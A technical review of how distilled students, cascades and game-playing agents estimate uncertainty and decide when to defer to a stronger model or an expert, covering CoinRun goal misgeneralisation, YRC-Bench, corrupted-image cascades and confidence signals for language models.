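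The familiar data were Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative. A student with softmax outputs detected film reviews as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.45, close to the teacher's 0.40. On YouTube comments, the student had 0.92 and the teacher 0.86. A student with Dirichlet outputs reached 0.82 on film reviews and 0.96 on YouTube comments. Nemani and colleagues observe that a student can't outperform its teacher by copying it, and attribute the improvement over the teacher to side effects such as the shape of the Dirichlet output and early stopping.

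Some of these scores overstate the Dirichlet student's ability to spot new inputs. Its AUROC on Yahoo questions was 1.00, but that task has ten classes and the Amazon task has two. Its average entropy on the Yahoo questions was 2.16, while the highest possible entropy with two classes is 0.69, so the number of classes alone could separate most Yahoo questions from Amazon reviews. Film reviews have the same two labels as Amazon reviews, and a model that is unsure about them may defer many it would have classified correctly.

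Both of these studies used classification, where the student can copy the teacher's probability for every class. A model that writes text has far too many possible answers for that, so developers commonly train the student on one sampled answer per question. If the teacher would answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, the student is trained on only one of the two. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) tested this by distilling GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's, so the students were overconfident relative to it.

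Sampling five answers per question instead of one raised the R² between the students' variation and the teacher's from 0.071 to 0.138, which is still a weak match. In another experiment, where every student had the same teacher outputs and starting weights, the difference in spread was negligible and slightly in the other direction, so single-answer training doesn't always narrow the spread. Cui and Pei did not test unfamiliar questions.

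Distillation seems to preserve accuracy under shift least well. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) observe that students trail their teachers by substantially more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. After ordinary distillation, one student, a DeBERTa model with 71 million parameters, scored 82.0% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 52.3% on HANS, a test designed to defeat shortcuts based on shared words, where guessing gives 50%. On finding answers in a passage, its F1 score fell from 70.6% on familiar questions to 28.2% on real search queries.

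Training on paraphrases, with more weight on those where the teacher's answer stayed the same, raised the score on search queries to 52.1%. Equal weights gave 51.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the paraphrases themselves. The score on familiar questions dropped to 51.4%, a loss that outweighs the gain for a cascade that receives mostly familiar questions. Low accuracy on new inputs is tolerable in a cascade if confidence falls too, but Kannangara and Dutta did not measure confidence.

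### Deferring back to the teacher

Kim and colleagues mention routing and abstention as uses for a better-calibrated student. But none of these studies measures how many errors remain when the student's uncertain inputs are sent to the teacher, and good detection scores aren't enough to predict that number.

In most of the image experiments, the teacher and student have the same list of classes. If the student flags a viceroy butterfly, which is not on the list, and defers to the teacher, the teacher can't classify it correctly either. Deferring helps only if the teacher can decline to answer, or if the operator sends the image to a model or person with broader knowledge.

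A student that copies its teacher's uncertainty can also defer the wrong inputs. The best rule defers when the teacher is much more likely than the student to be right. Suppose the teacher and student each have a 55% chance of answering one question correctly, and the student reports 55% confidence. On a second question, the teacher has a 95% chance and the student only 60%, but the student has learned to report the teacher's 95%. A cascade that defers when the student's confidence is below 80% will defer the first question, which doesn't improve expected accuracy. It will keep the student's answer to the second, where deferring would have cut the chance of an error from 40% to 5%.

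## A game-playing agent that asks for help too late

An image classifier decides whether to defer once per picture, but a game-playing agent decides at every step, and its moves determine which inputs it receives next. Deferring late can therefore be nearly as bad as not deferring.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested self-deferral in CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, and every other outcome earns 0. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right. Plaut, one of the paper's co-authors, reports in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. But the agent has learned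 to run to the right-hand wall, so when the coin is in the middle of the level, it jumps over the coin and keeps going. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

Trinh's group trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places, to act as a supervisor. At any step in the test, the first agent could ask the expert to choose its next action, then resume control. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 levels. Asking didn't reduce the reward, so they compared the methods' average rewards at the same ask rate, the percentage of steps on which the agent asked.

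### Seven triggers

At each step, the agent's network gives every possible action a score, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, and draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Five triggers use these numbers. The agent asks if:

- the highest probability is low
- the highest score is low
- the probability of the action it drew is low
- the score of the action it drew is low
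- the entropy of the probabilities is high

Suppose the agent gives a 70% probability to moving right, 20% to jumping and 10% to moving left, and draws "left". The highest probability is 0.7, the probability of the drawn action is 0.1 and the entropy is 1.16 bits.

The other two triggers use Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that maps training inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One trigger applies it to the raw game image, and the other to the agent's features from the layer just before the action scores.

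The researchers set every threshold by running the agent on the training levels, recording each score at every step, and taking percentiles of the results. With the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asks whenever its confidence falls within the lowest fifth of the values recorded in training. For the action-based triggers, the ask rate on the altered levels was very close to the chosen percentile. This is a bad sign, because the 20th percentile flags 20% of steps on the training levels by construction, and an agent that was noticeably less confident on the altered levels would have asked more often.

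### Asking at the wall

Every trigger improved on the agent's unaided reward, even at low ask rates, and the five action-based triggers did about equally well. But when Trinh and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin. It usually asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. In training, the agent normally reached the coin at that wall and the level ended, so being there while the level continued was new to it in a way that the misplaced coin apparently was not.

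The anomaly detectors did better than the action-based triggers. The one that used the agent's features was clearly better, but the one that used raw images was only slightly better, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

The researchers then had the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This did significantly better than all five action-based triggers and about as well as the two anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect timing is the reason. Suppose the agent takes 50 steps to reach the wall. If it asks at random on 20% of steps, it gets about ten expert moves on the way, some of them before it passes the coin. A trigger that fires only at the wall gets no expert moves before then. If the coin is 30 steps back, the expert needs at least 30 moves to return to it, and more if the agent takes over along the way and heads right again.

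The detector that used the agent's features also asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its good score may therefore be due more to the timing of its requests than to anything it detected. Almost any help from an expert raises the reward, so beating an agent that gets no help is weak evidence that a trigger detects unfamiliar situations. To show that it does, a trigger needs to beat random requests made at the same rate.

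### Whether the agent's features include the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the altered levels to find out how much better a trigger could be. At each step, these policies chose between the agent's action and the expert's. An operator couldn't normally train such a policy, because doing so requires having the test levels in advance. One policy took the raw image as input, and the other took only the agent's features. Both did far better than every trigger, and better than the expert playing alone.

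The policy given images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Every level has a coin, so "present" presumably means on screen. The policy given the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. Its requests did not depend on the coin's position. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent must choose whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there works well without any information about the coin.

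The researchers conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. In training, going right always led to the coin, so a feature for the coin would have helped little, much as a feature for muzzles helped little in classifying cats, trucks and aeroplanes. If so, no trigger computed from those features could respond to the coin.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Using a faint coin signal would add little to a policy that already does well by asking near ledges, so the policy might not use the signal even if it exists. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to train a classifier to tell from the agent's features whether the coin is on screen, as Li and colleagues did with their oracle for novel photographs. The features also contained enough information for a very good asking policy, though finding that policy required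 training on the altered levels.

### Narrow training data

Trinh and colleagues attribute the missing coin partly to PPO, which they say fails to capture parts of the world that don't immediately affect reward. One game and one algorithm are weak evidence for that, and other experiments with CoinRun suggest that the training levels matter at least as much. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the misplaced-coin test, found that agents ignored the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training on levels where the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20%.

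An agent like that must have some feature for the coin, because running to the wall no longer reliably earns the reward. But it also no longer needs help with misplaced coins. The same problem could recur with anything else that never varied in training, and a developer may not know what that is.

The algorithm matters too. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard agent with one trained by ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Both learned on levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent then trained further on altered levels, without reward information, and learned to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, in an idealised limit, training an agent to minimise its worst-case regret prevents this kind of failure, while training it to maximise average reward doesn't.

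Some agents that misgeneralise still respond to the intended goal. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese near the top right of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, so its network evidently responds to the cheese. A trigger based on that network's features would at least have a signal to detect.

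### When the expert keeps control

A 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarises, changed one rule so that the expert plays the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the expert. Deep SVDD and a trigger based on an ensemble of networks did not beat this baseline. The two best methods were asking when the highest action probability fell below a threshold and asking with a fixed probability at each step.

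In 2024, the confidence threshold did worse than asking at random at each step, and the new rule probably explains its recovery. If the expert keeps control, asking late does almost no harm, because a single request at the wall lets the expert walk all the way back to the coin.

Asking for help at random also works better than one might expect. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step and would reach the coin within 50 steps, the chance that it hands over control before then is at most about 40%. If it gets stuck at the wall instead, the chance that it hands over by step 500 is more than 99%. Help therefore goes mainly to the levels where something has gone wrong, even though the rule uses no information about the game.

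Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun, and calls all the methods moderately successful at best. If the wrong goal did damage, help after several hundred steps could be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the choice of when to ask for help as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent that waits gains evidence about whether it needs help but risks taking an action it cannot undo.

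### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control", a benchmark to test whether such results hold more widely. Its 19 environments are three grid-world puzzles, eleven video games and five robotic manipulation tasks. In each, a novice that has mastered the training tasks faces harder or altered ones and can call on an expert at any step. The benchmark includes CoinRun, but makes the levels harder rather than deliberately moving the coin.

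Unlike the 2024 experiments, the benchmark charges for help. Whenever the expert acts, the reward for that step becomes

*reward − α · (expert's average reward per step)*

If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 points per step. With α = 0.5, each request deducts 0.1 points, so 20 requests deduct 2 of the 10 points. The benchmark runs each method with several values of α between 0 and 1 and combines the results into one score.

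Choosing a threshold is hard because the novice never meets the expert or the test tasks before the test. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation on the training tasks, where the novice stands in for the expert and a weaker, less-trained copy stands in for the novice. This requires only a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do on the test tasks. They left out environments where they could not make the copy's performance match that level closely enough. In most of the remaining environments, choosing thresholds under the true test conditions would have made little difference. A developer could try the same method with a small model, using an even weaker model in its place.

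The group compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, asking for help at random, with the probability chosen by this simulation, beat more sophisticated methods. Triggers based on the novice's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Trinh's group had found the opposite ranking in CoinRun.

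That comparison is weak evidence about novelty detection in general. Deep SVDD was the only detector of its kind in the benchmark, and it ran with its software's default settings. The paper's deferral rules for Deep SVDD also conflict. In the main text, the novice defers when an input is far from the centre of the sphere, but in the appendix, it defers when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the experiments followed the appendix, the novice would have asked for help with the most familiar inputs.

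As in the earlier study, the researchers estimated the best possible performance by training policies on the test tasks. These policies did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 environments. In four of the five robotic tasks, even the worst of them beat the best practical method by 21% to 40%. In three exceptions, simple triggers came close to the best possible score. The danger in one of these environments is a strip of lava, and the novice's confidence drops sharply near the edge.

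The results partly support the diagnosis from CoinRun. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained on the test tasks did better when given the raw observations than when given only the novice's features or action probabilities. A network can evidently learn to do a task without computing what it needs to predict when it will fail.

But missing information is not always the problem. In the fifth robotic task, packing boxes, a policy that saw only the novice's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best threshold on the novice's outputs scored 0.73. The probabilities contained useful information that a threshold on a single number could not capture. Danesh and colleagues conclude that future methods should consider more complex rules for asking. However, the policies trained on the test tasks also benefited from having seen those tasks, so more complex rules alone may not close the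 gap.

### Detecting changes in a sequence

Novelty detection is harder for agents than for image classifiers, because a sequence can be abnormal even if every observation in it looks normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, with nine kinds of fault introduced a third of the way through each run. The best detector for sensor noise had an AUROC of 0.999. When observations arrived up to ten steps late, the best AUROC was 0.697, because each delayed observation was a normal one at the wrong time. When the craft responded abnormally only to its main engine, the best was 0.636.

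The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, then measures the prediction error. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. A misplaced coin is novel in a similar way to a delayed observation, because the coin and the scenery are both familiar and only their arrangement is new.

Mittag and colleagues also found that some detectors' scores drift as a run goes on, even when nothing is wrong. Such a detector can seem to catch faults that begin partway through a run. They therefore compared each faulty run with a normal run at the same step, which lowered one apparently strong detector's AUROC to 0.539. An evaluation of help requests needs a similar control, because a trigger that tends to fire late will often fire after a mistake whether or not it has detected one.

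An agent's uncertainty sometimes rises when its surroundings change. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and let them consult a language model when their uncertainty passed a threshold. They measured uncertainty by running the agent's network 100 times per step with random parts switched off. An agent trained on 8×8 maps asked for help at every step on smaller maps, where it almost never reached the goal alone. It succeeded in 95% of episodes on the smallest maps with help from a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, but almost always failed with models of 3 to 14 billion. The agent was right to ask for help on these maps, but asking at every step doesn't reduce use of the language model.

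### Learning when to ask

An alternative to measuring uncertainty is to learn from experience when help is useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) does this for exploring robots by predicting how useful an intervention will be from the robot's state and the outcomes of past interventions. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested the idea on language-model agents, with random requests as a control. A cheap model carries out a long task and can get advice from a stronger one at certain points. A separate controller decides when, based on the stage of the task, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the cheap model has already had advice. The controller learns from whether the whole task succeeds, minus a penalty for each consultation.

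The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Who decides when to ask | Software engineering | Terminal tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheap model alone) | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| The system's own language model | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| Chance | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| Learned controller | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Nobody (stronger model alone) | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

When the language model coordinating the work decided for itself when to ask for help, it asked about once every two tasks, and 64% to 77% of its requests came in the final third of a task. The CoinRun agent also asked late, but the outcome here was better. On software engineering tasks, the model did about as well as random asking with roughly a sixth as many requests. Late requests can also be reasonable. On the same tasks, more than half of the learned controller's requests came just before the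 agent submitted its work, when it could still correct errors.

On software engineering tasks, the controller completed 20 percentage points more tasks than asking at random did, with a similar number of consultations, so better timing can make a large difference. In 58% of the remaining failures, the main problem was that the cheap model didn't act on relevant advice it had received. Sowietzki and colleagues trained and tested the controller on different tasks from the same benchmarks, which is a much smaller change than moving the coin. The controller's advantage over random asking was smallest on the terminal tasks, the most varied of the three sets.

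## Image cascades when the pictures are degraded

A camera can fog up, lose focus or develop sensor noise after months of working well. This is covariate shift, since the pictures change while their correct labels stay the same. Under the ideal rule given earlier, a cascade defers a picture if the stronger model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost c of a call. Degradation changes both chances, and the small model's confidence is at best an estimate of its own.

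### When the small model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the small model's true chance of being right works as well as the ideal rule under one condition. The inputs that the small model is least likely to get right must also be the ones where the stronger model helps most. Degraded pictures can easily break this condition, as in this invented example:

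| Picture | Small model right | Stronger model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Slightly blurred | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Very noisy | 30% | 32% | 2 points |

If a call must gain more than 10 points to be worthwhile, the ideal rule defers only the blurred picture. No confidence threshold can do that, because any threshold high enough to defer the blurred picture also defers the noisy one.

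Jitkrittum and colleagues produced a similar failure by training the stronger model on all of ImageNet's dog pictures but as few as 2% of the others. Confidence-based deferral kept sending it pictures of other things. They did better with a learned rule, a very small network that used the small model's probabilities to predict whether the stronger model would be right where the small one was wrong. Learned rules also helped when some classes were rare in training but common in the test. But they can overfit, and one did when the stronger model had been trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, which made that model's errors harder to predict. The experiments didn't include corrupted pictures, and a rule trained only on clean ones would have no examples of noise causing the stronger model to fail.

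### Calibration on corrupted pictures

A fixed threshold also relies on calibration. When degradation lowers accuracy more than confidence, the same threshold lets through worse answers.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures in 16 ways at five strengths. This early large-scale test found that calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median gap between confidence and accuracy on distorted pictures was 0.127. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures reduced the median to 0.049, and an ensemble of ten networks reduced it to 0.037. But in the worst quarter of cases, the gap was at least 0.288 for the ordinary network, 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble.

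Five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit. But if a small model uses 20% of the stronger model's compute, five of them use as much as the stronger model, and the cascade saves no compute.

Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, found the same problem inside single networks that have six exits and stop computing once one is confident enough. On corrupted CIFAR pictures, these networks more often stopped before reaching an exit that had the right answer. Requiring more confidence didn't close the gap, because later exits sometimes misclassified pictures that an earlier exit had classified correctly.

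### A cascade tuned on clean pictures

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested two cascades on degraded pictures, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. In each, a small convolutional network answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise defers to a ResNet-18. The researchers trained both cascades only on clean pictures and kept the threshold fixed throughout.

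They tuned the small networks with Gatekeeper, the method behind the cost example at the start, which Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) describe in *I Know What I Don't Know*. Its loss treats right and wrong answers differently:

*loss = α · (cross-entropy where the model is right) + (1 − α) · (distance from uniform probabilities where it is wrong)*

This is much like outlier exposure with the model's own mistakes as the outliers. A smaller α lowers confidence on mistakes more, but the model also gets more answers wrong. Mitra and colleagues chose α = 0.9, which gave the most accurate cascades.

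They measured the signal with Gatekeeper's deferral score. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of pictures and the stronger model on 90%, and that the small model gets wrong every picture the stronger one gets wrong. Deferring a random 40% of the pictures gives an accuracy of 72%. Deferring exactly the 40% that the small model gets wrong gives 90%. A signal that reaches 81% gives half of the possible improvement over random deferral. The deferral score makes this comparison across all deferral rates, with 0 meaning no better than random and 1 meaning ideal. It measures how well confidence ranks the pictures, so moving the threshold can't change it.

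On clean pictures the cascades came close to the stronger model's accuracy:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 75.2% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-18 alone | 94.1% | 77.1% |
| Cascade | 92.2% | 74.4% |
| Share deferred | 50.5% | 78.7% |
| Deferral score | 0.686 | 0.667 |

Mitra and colleagues also report a tenfold cut in carbon emissions on CIFAR-100, which is hard to reconcile with the table. A cascade that runs ResNet-18 on 79% of the pictures can save at most 21% of the compute needed to run it on all of them. The reported emissions are also lower for the cascade than for the small model alone, although the cascade runs the small model on every picture.

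### Noise that spoils the signal

Adding noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures lowered the deferral score from 0.686 to about 0.35. ResNet-18 was still clearly better than the small model, so there was plenty to gain from deferring. Confidence had become a much poorer guide to which pictures to defer, though it was still better than choosing at random.

The accuracies reported for this case don't fit together. At the mildest level of noise, ResNet-18 scored 84% and the small model 67%, yet the cascade's accuracy across all levels ranged from only about 38% to 58%. A cascade can do worse than its small model only if ResNet-18 does worse than the small model on the pictures it receives. That is very unlikely here, because ResNet-18 was much better overall and the deferral score was positive. Mitra and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also give the gap between 84% and 67% as 27 points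 instead of 17, so the small model's true accuracy may have been 57%. Even then, a cascade at 58% would be deferring very little, since sending a random 4% of the pictures to ResNet-18 would add that one point. If only the reported accuracies are wrong, the drop in the deferral score is still valid.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, found a more gradual decline in an ImageNet cascade, using a rule closer to the ideal one. They group clean validation pictures by the small model's confidence and measure how much more confident the large model is, on average, in each group. The cascade then defers new pictures in the groups where this advantage is largest. Their score is the share of the accuracy gap between the models that the cascade recovers, averaged over all budgets, and random deferral gets 0.5. The cascade scored 0.80 on clean pictures and between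 0.77 and 0.82 with mild corruption. At the strongest level of corruption, it scored 0.64 for noise, 0.60 for motion blur and 0.54 for fog. In heavy fog it therefore kept only about a seventh of its clean advantage over random deferral, although Hao and colleagues describe these results as well above random.

### When the stronger model fails too

Noise did more damage on CIFAR-100. The cascade's accuracy fell from 74% on clean pictures to about 46% at the mildest level and 10% at the most severe, where both models were wrong on more than 90% of the pictures. Better confidence estimates would hardly help at that level, because deferring to the stronger model would correct almost no errors. The deferral score also becomes hard to interpret, since it divides by a possible improvement that is close to zero.

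The ideal rule would stop deferring in this situation, which saves money but leaves the small model's wrong answers in place. A cascade that can also decline to answer has a better choice. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and give declining a fixed loss d. The expected losses are then

*answer: 1 − P(small model is right)*

*defer: 1 − P(stronger model is right) + c*

*decline: d*

and the cascade picks the smallest. With c = 0.05 and d = 0.5, the average clean CIFAR-100 picture has losses of 0.64, 0.28 and 0.5, so the cascade defers. Under severe noise the first two losses are above 0.90 and 0.95, so it declines, and an operator could ask for another picture.

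Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes predicts whether routing fails, as on the 10-class task, or the models themselves fail, as on the 100-class one. Two datasets can't establish that, because CIFAR-100 also has far fewer training pictures per class, and both models were less accurate on it to begin with.

### Confidence that rises as pictures get worse

The researchers also degraded pictures gradually, over sequences of 30 frames. The CIFAR-10 cascade's accuracy dropped from 92% to between 80% and 85%. It should have deferred more pictures as a result, but the share it deferred fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74% to between 51% and 59%, and the share deferred fell from 78.7% to around 60%.

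At the same time, the cascade's answer changed less often from one frame to the next. With weather effects on CIFAR-10, such changes fell by 67%. An operator watching this system would see steady answers and a falling bill while accuracy got worse. (Mitra and colleagues don't say what they compared the changes with, and a sequence of identical clean frames would have none at all. The drop in deferral doesn't depend on that comparison.)

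### Satellite pictures under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence in 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial pictures, seven from ordinary photographs, and one was a random baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features, and tested it on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and nearly every model became overconfident.

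On average, 9.9% of the test pictures were both misclassified with more than 90% confidence and farther than the median distance from their clean versions in feature space. A cascade with a confidence threshold of 90% or lower would accept all of these errors. The distance condition excludes half of the pictures by definition, so the total share of confident errors may be higher.

The study included no stronger model. The researchers tested deferral by setting aside the 10% of pictures with the lowest confidence, and the resulting gain in accuracy shrank to about zero as corruption increased. Low accuracy explains part of the decline, because if only 15% of the answers are right, even a perfect signal that removes 10% of the pictures can raise accuracy on the rest only to 16.7%.

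Their other measure avoids fixing the share at 10%. It averages the error rate over every share of pictures the model might answer, and subtracts what a perfect ranking would achieve. The result was 0.038 on clean pictures, 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest. For a model with accuracy a, a random ranking would score

*−a · ln a*

which is about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the three average accuracies. By this rough calculation, confidence closes about three quarters of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one on clean pictures, half of it under medium cloud and 30% under the heaviest. It still carries some information, though not about the errors made with high confidence.

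Lehmann and colleagues propose looking at the features instead, using either the distance detectors that other researchers use to spot unseen classes or TARDIS, a detector for satellite pictures that uses a network's internal activations. They didn't test whether this improves deferral, and their findings suggest it may work less well for encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures. Under corruption, the features of these encoders changed less than those of the other encoders but lost just as much information about the task. These encoders also made more of the confident errors, 14% against 6%, so a distance detector would have less change to measure in the encoders that most need it. The pattern has exceptions. The features of one satellite encoder, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all.

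At the heaviest level, cloud covers the whole picture. A larger network would probably fail on it too, so waiting for a clearer picture makes more sense than deferring.

### Better training and extra checks

In the satellite study, recalibrating on clean pictures with temperature scaling still left the satellite-trained encoders with an average calibration error of 0.40 under medium cloud. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty directly, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Calibration on clean pictures was also a poor basis for choosing an encoder, because it produced a ranking almost unrelated to the one under medium cloud.

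Training on distorted pictures works better. Mehra and colleagues trained their networks with AugMix, which blends several random distortions of each training picture, and the networks became better calibrated and less often stopped too early. Updating the network's normalisation statistics on the corrupted pictures raised accuracy considerably but barely changed calibration. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports a training method that added 13 points to the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on defocused CIFAR-10 pictures.

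Another option is to alter the picture slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that a combination of six such checks did worse than plain confidence on clean pictures. But on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, a check that only blurred the picture separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap between the top two class scores. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the answer changes, the noise probably caused the original one. The check requires running the small model twice, which raises the cascade's compute from 30% to 50% of the stronger model's in the earlier example.

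However, the operator has to know which corruption to expect. Adding the six checks to confidence improved AUROC on noisy pictures by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled pictures with the same corruption. When they fitted it on every other family of corruption instead, the gain was 0.002, and the same procedure made results on blurred pictures worse.

### Thresholds that adapt

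Mitra and colleagues suggest a threshold that adapts to degraded pictures, but leave it to future work. Even a cautious fixed threshold has limits. Jaeger and colleagues tried choosing a threshold on validation data to keep the error rate below 15% with a chosen probability. The guarantee failed on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, first for the less strict settings.

An operator has to notice the change before adapting the threshold, and a batch of pictures shows it much better than a single one. Suppose confidence varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2, and fog lowers the average by 0.05. That drop is very hard to detect from one picture, but the average of 400 pictures has a standard error of only 0.01, so the drop is five times the standard error. Averaging works for a fogged lens, which affects every picture, but not for rare novelties. If one picture in a hundred shows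 a new kind of object and confidence on it is 0.3 lower, the average falls by only 0.003, which is less than the standard error.

Kalita and Singh provide some evidence that a model's confidence can serve as an alarm for corrupted data. They set the alarm's threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others, where its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on clean and corrupted data, was 0.94. They also estimated the model's accuracy on corrupted pictures without labels. They chose a confidence level so that the share of clean pictures above it matched the model's accuracy on clean pictures, then used the share of new pictures above that level as the estimate. The estimate was off by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.091 for averaging the model's confidence.

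Both methods could fail on Mitra and colleagues' sequences. As accuracy fell, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures above the 0.7 threshold rose from about 50% to between 61% and 66%, so the estimate would probably have risen too. An alarm that responds only to falling confidence would not have gone off. A monitor should therefore flag changes in either direction, including an unexplained drop in deferrals.

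After an alarm, someone has to label a sample of the degraded pictures and run both models on it to find out whether deferring would help. With mild noise on CIFAR-10, deferring every picture would have given ResNet-18's accuracy of 84%, but lost the savings until the noise cleared. With severe noise on CIFAR-100, deferring them all would have sent the pictures to a stronger model that was wrong more than nine times in ten. A hundred labels are enough to estimate each model's accuracy to within about 10 points, which would easily distinguish these two cases.

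## Small language models that hand questions to larger ones

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to identify for a language model than for an image classifier. If a classifier was trained on ten classes, pictures of anything else are clearly unfamiliar. A language model's training text covers much of the internet, outsiders usually can't search it, and almost every question consists of familiar words. A question about where an obscure footballer was born looks like thousands of others, even if the training text never mentioned him. Familiarity also comes in degrees, because a fact may appear in the training text once or a million times.

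Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often it appeared in training.

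Most tests of deferral use "unfamiliar" in another sense, to mean that the questions come from collections that weren't used to fit the deferral rule. The model's training data may still include many similar questions.

### Four kinds of signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a softmax gives the probability of each possible next token. The simplest signal averages the log probabilities of the T tokens in the answer. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is lower for more confident answers:

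*perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))*

Perplexity requires no extra computation, but it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to Canberra as the capital of Australia may still split that probability between the answers "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. The operator samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. With five answers, the entropy is zero if all of them name Canberra and 0.97 bits if three name Canberra and two name Sydney. But sampling five answers multiplies the small model's computation by five, which can use up the cascade's savings, as an ensemble of five networks can.

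Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. It takes only a few extra tokens and works with commercial models whose providers hide token probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the hidden states h:

*P(answer is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))*

Developers fit the probe's parameters, w and b, on questions where they know whether the model was right. The probe can run before the model writes anything, so the cascade needn't generate an answer it will throw away. The operator needs access to the model's hidden states, which most commercial models don't provide.

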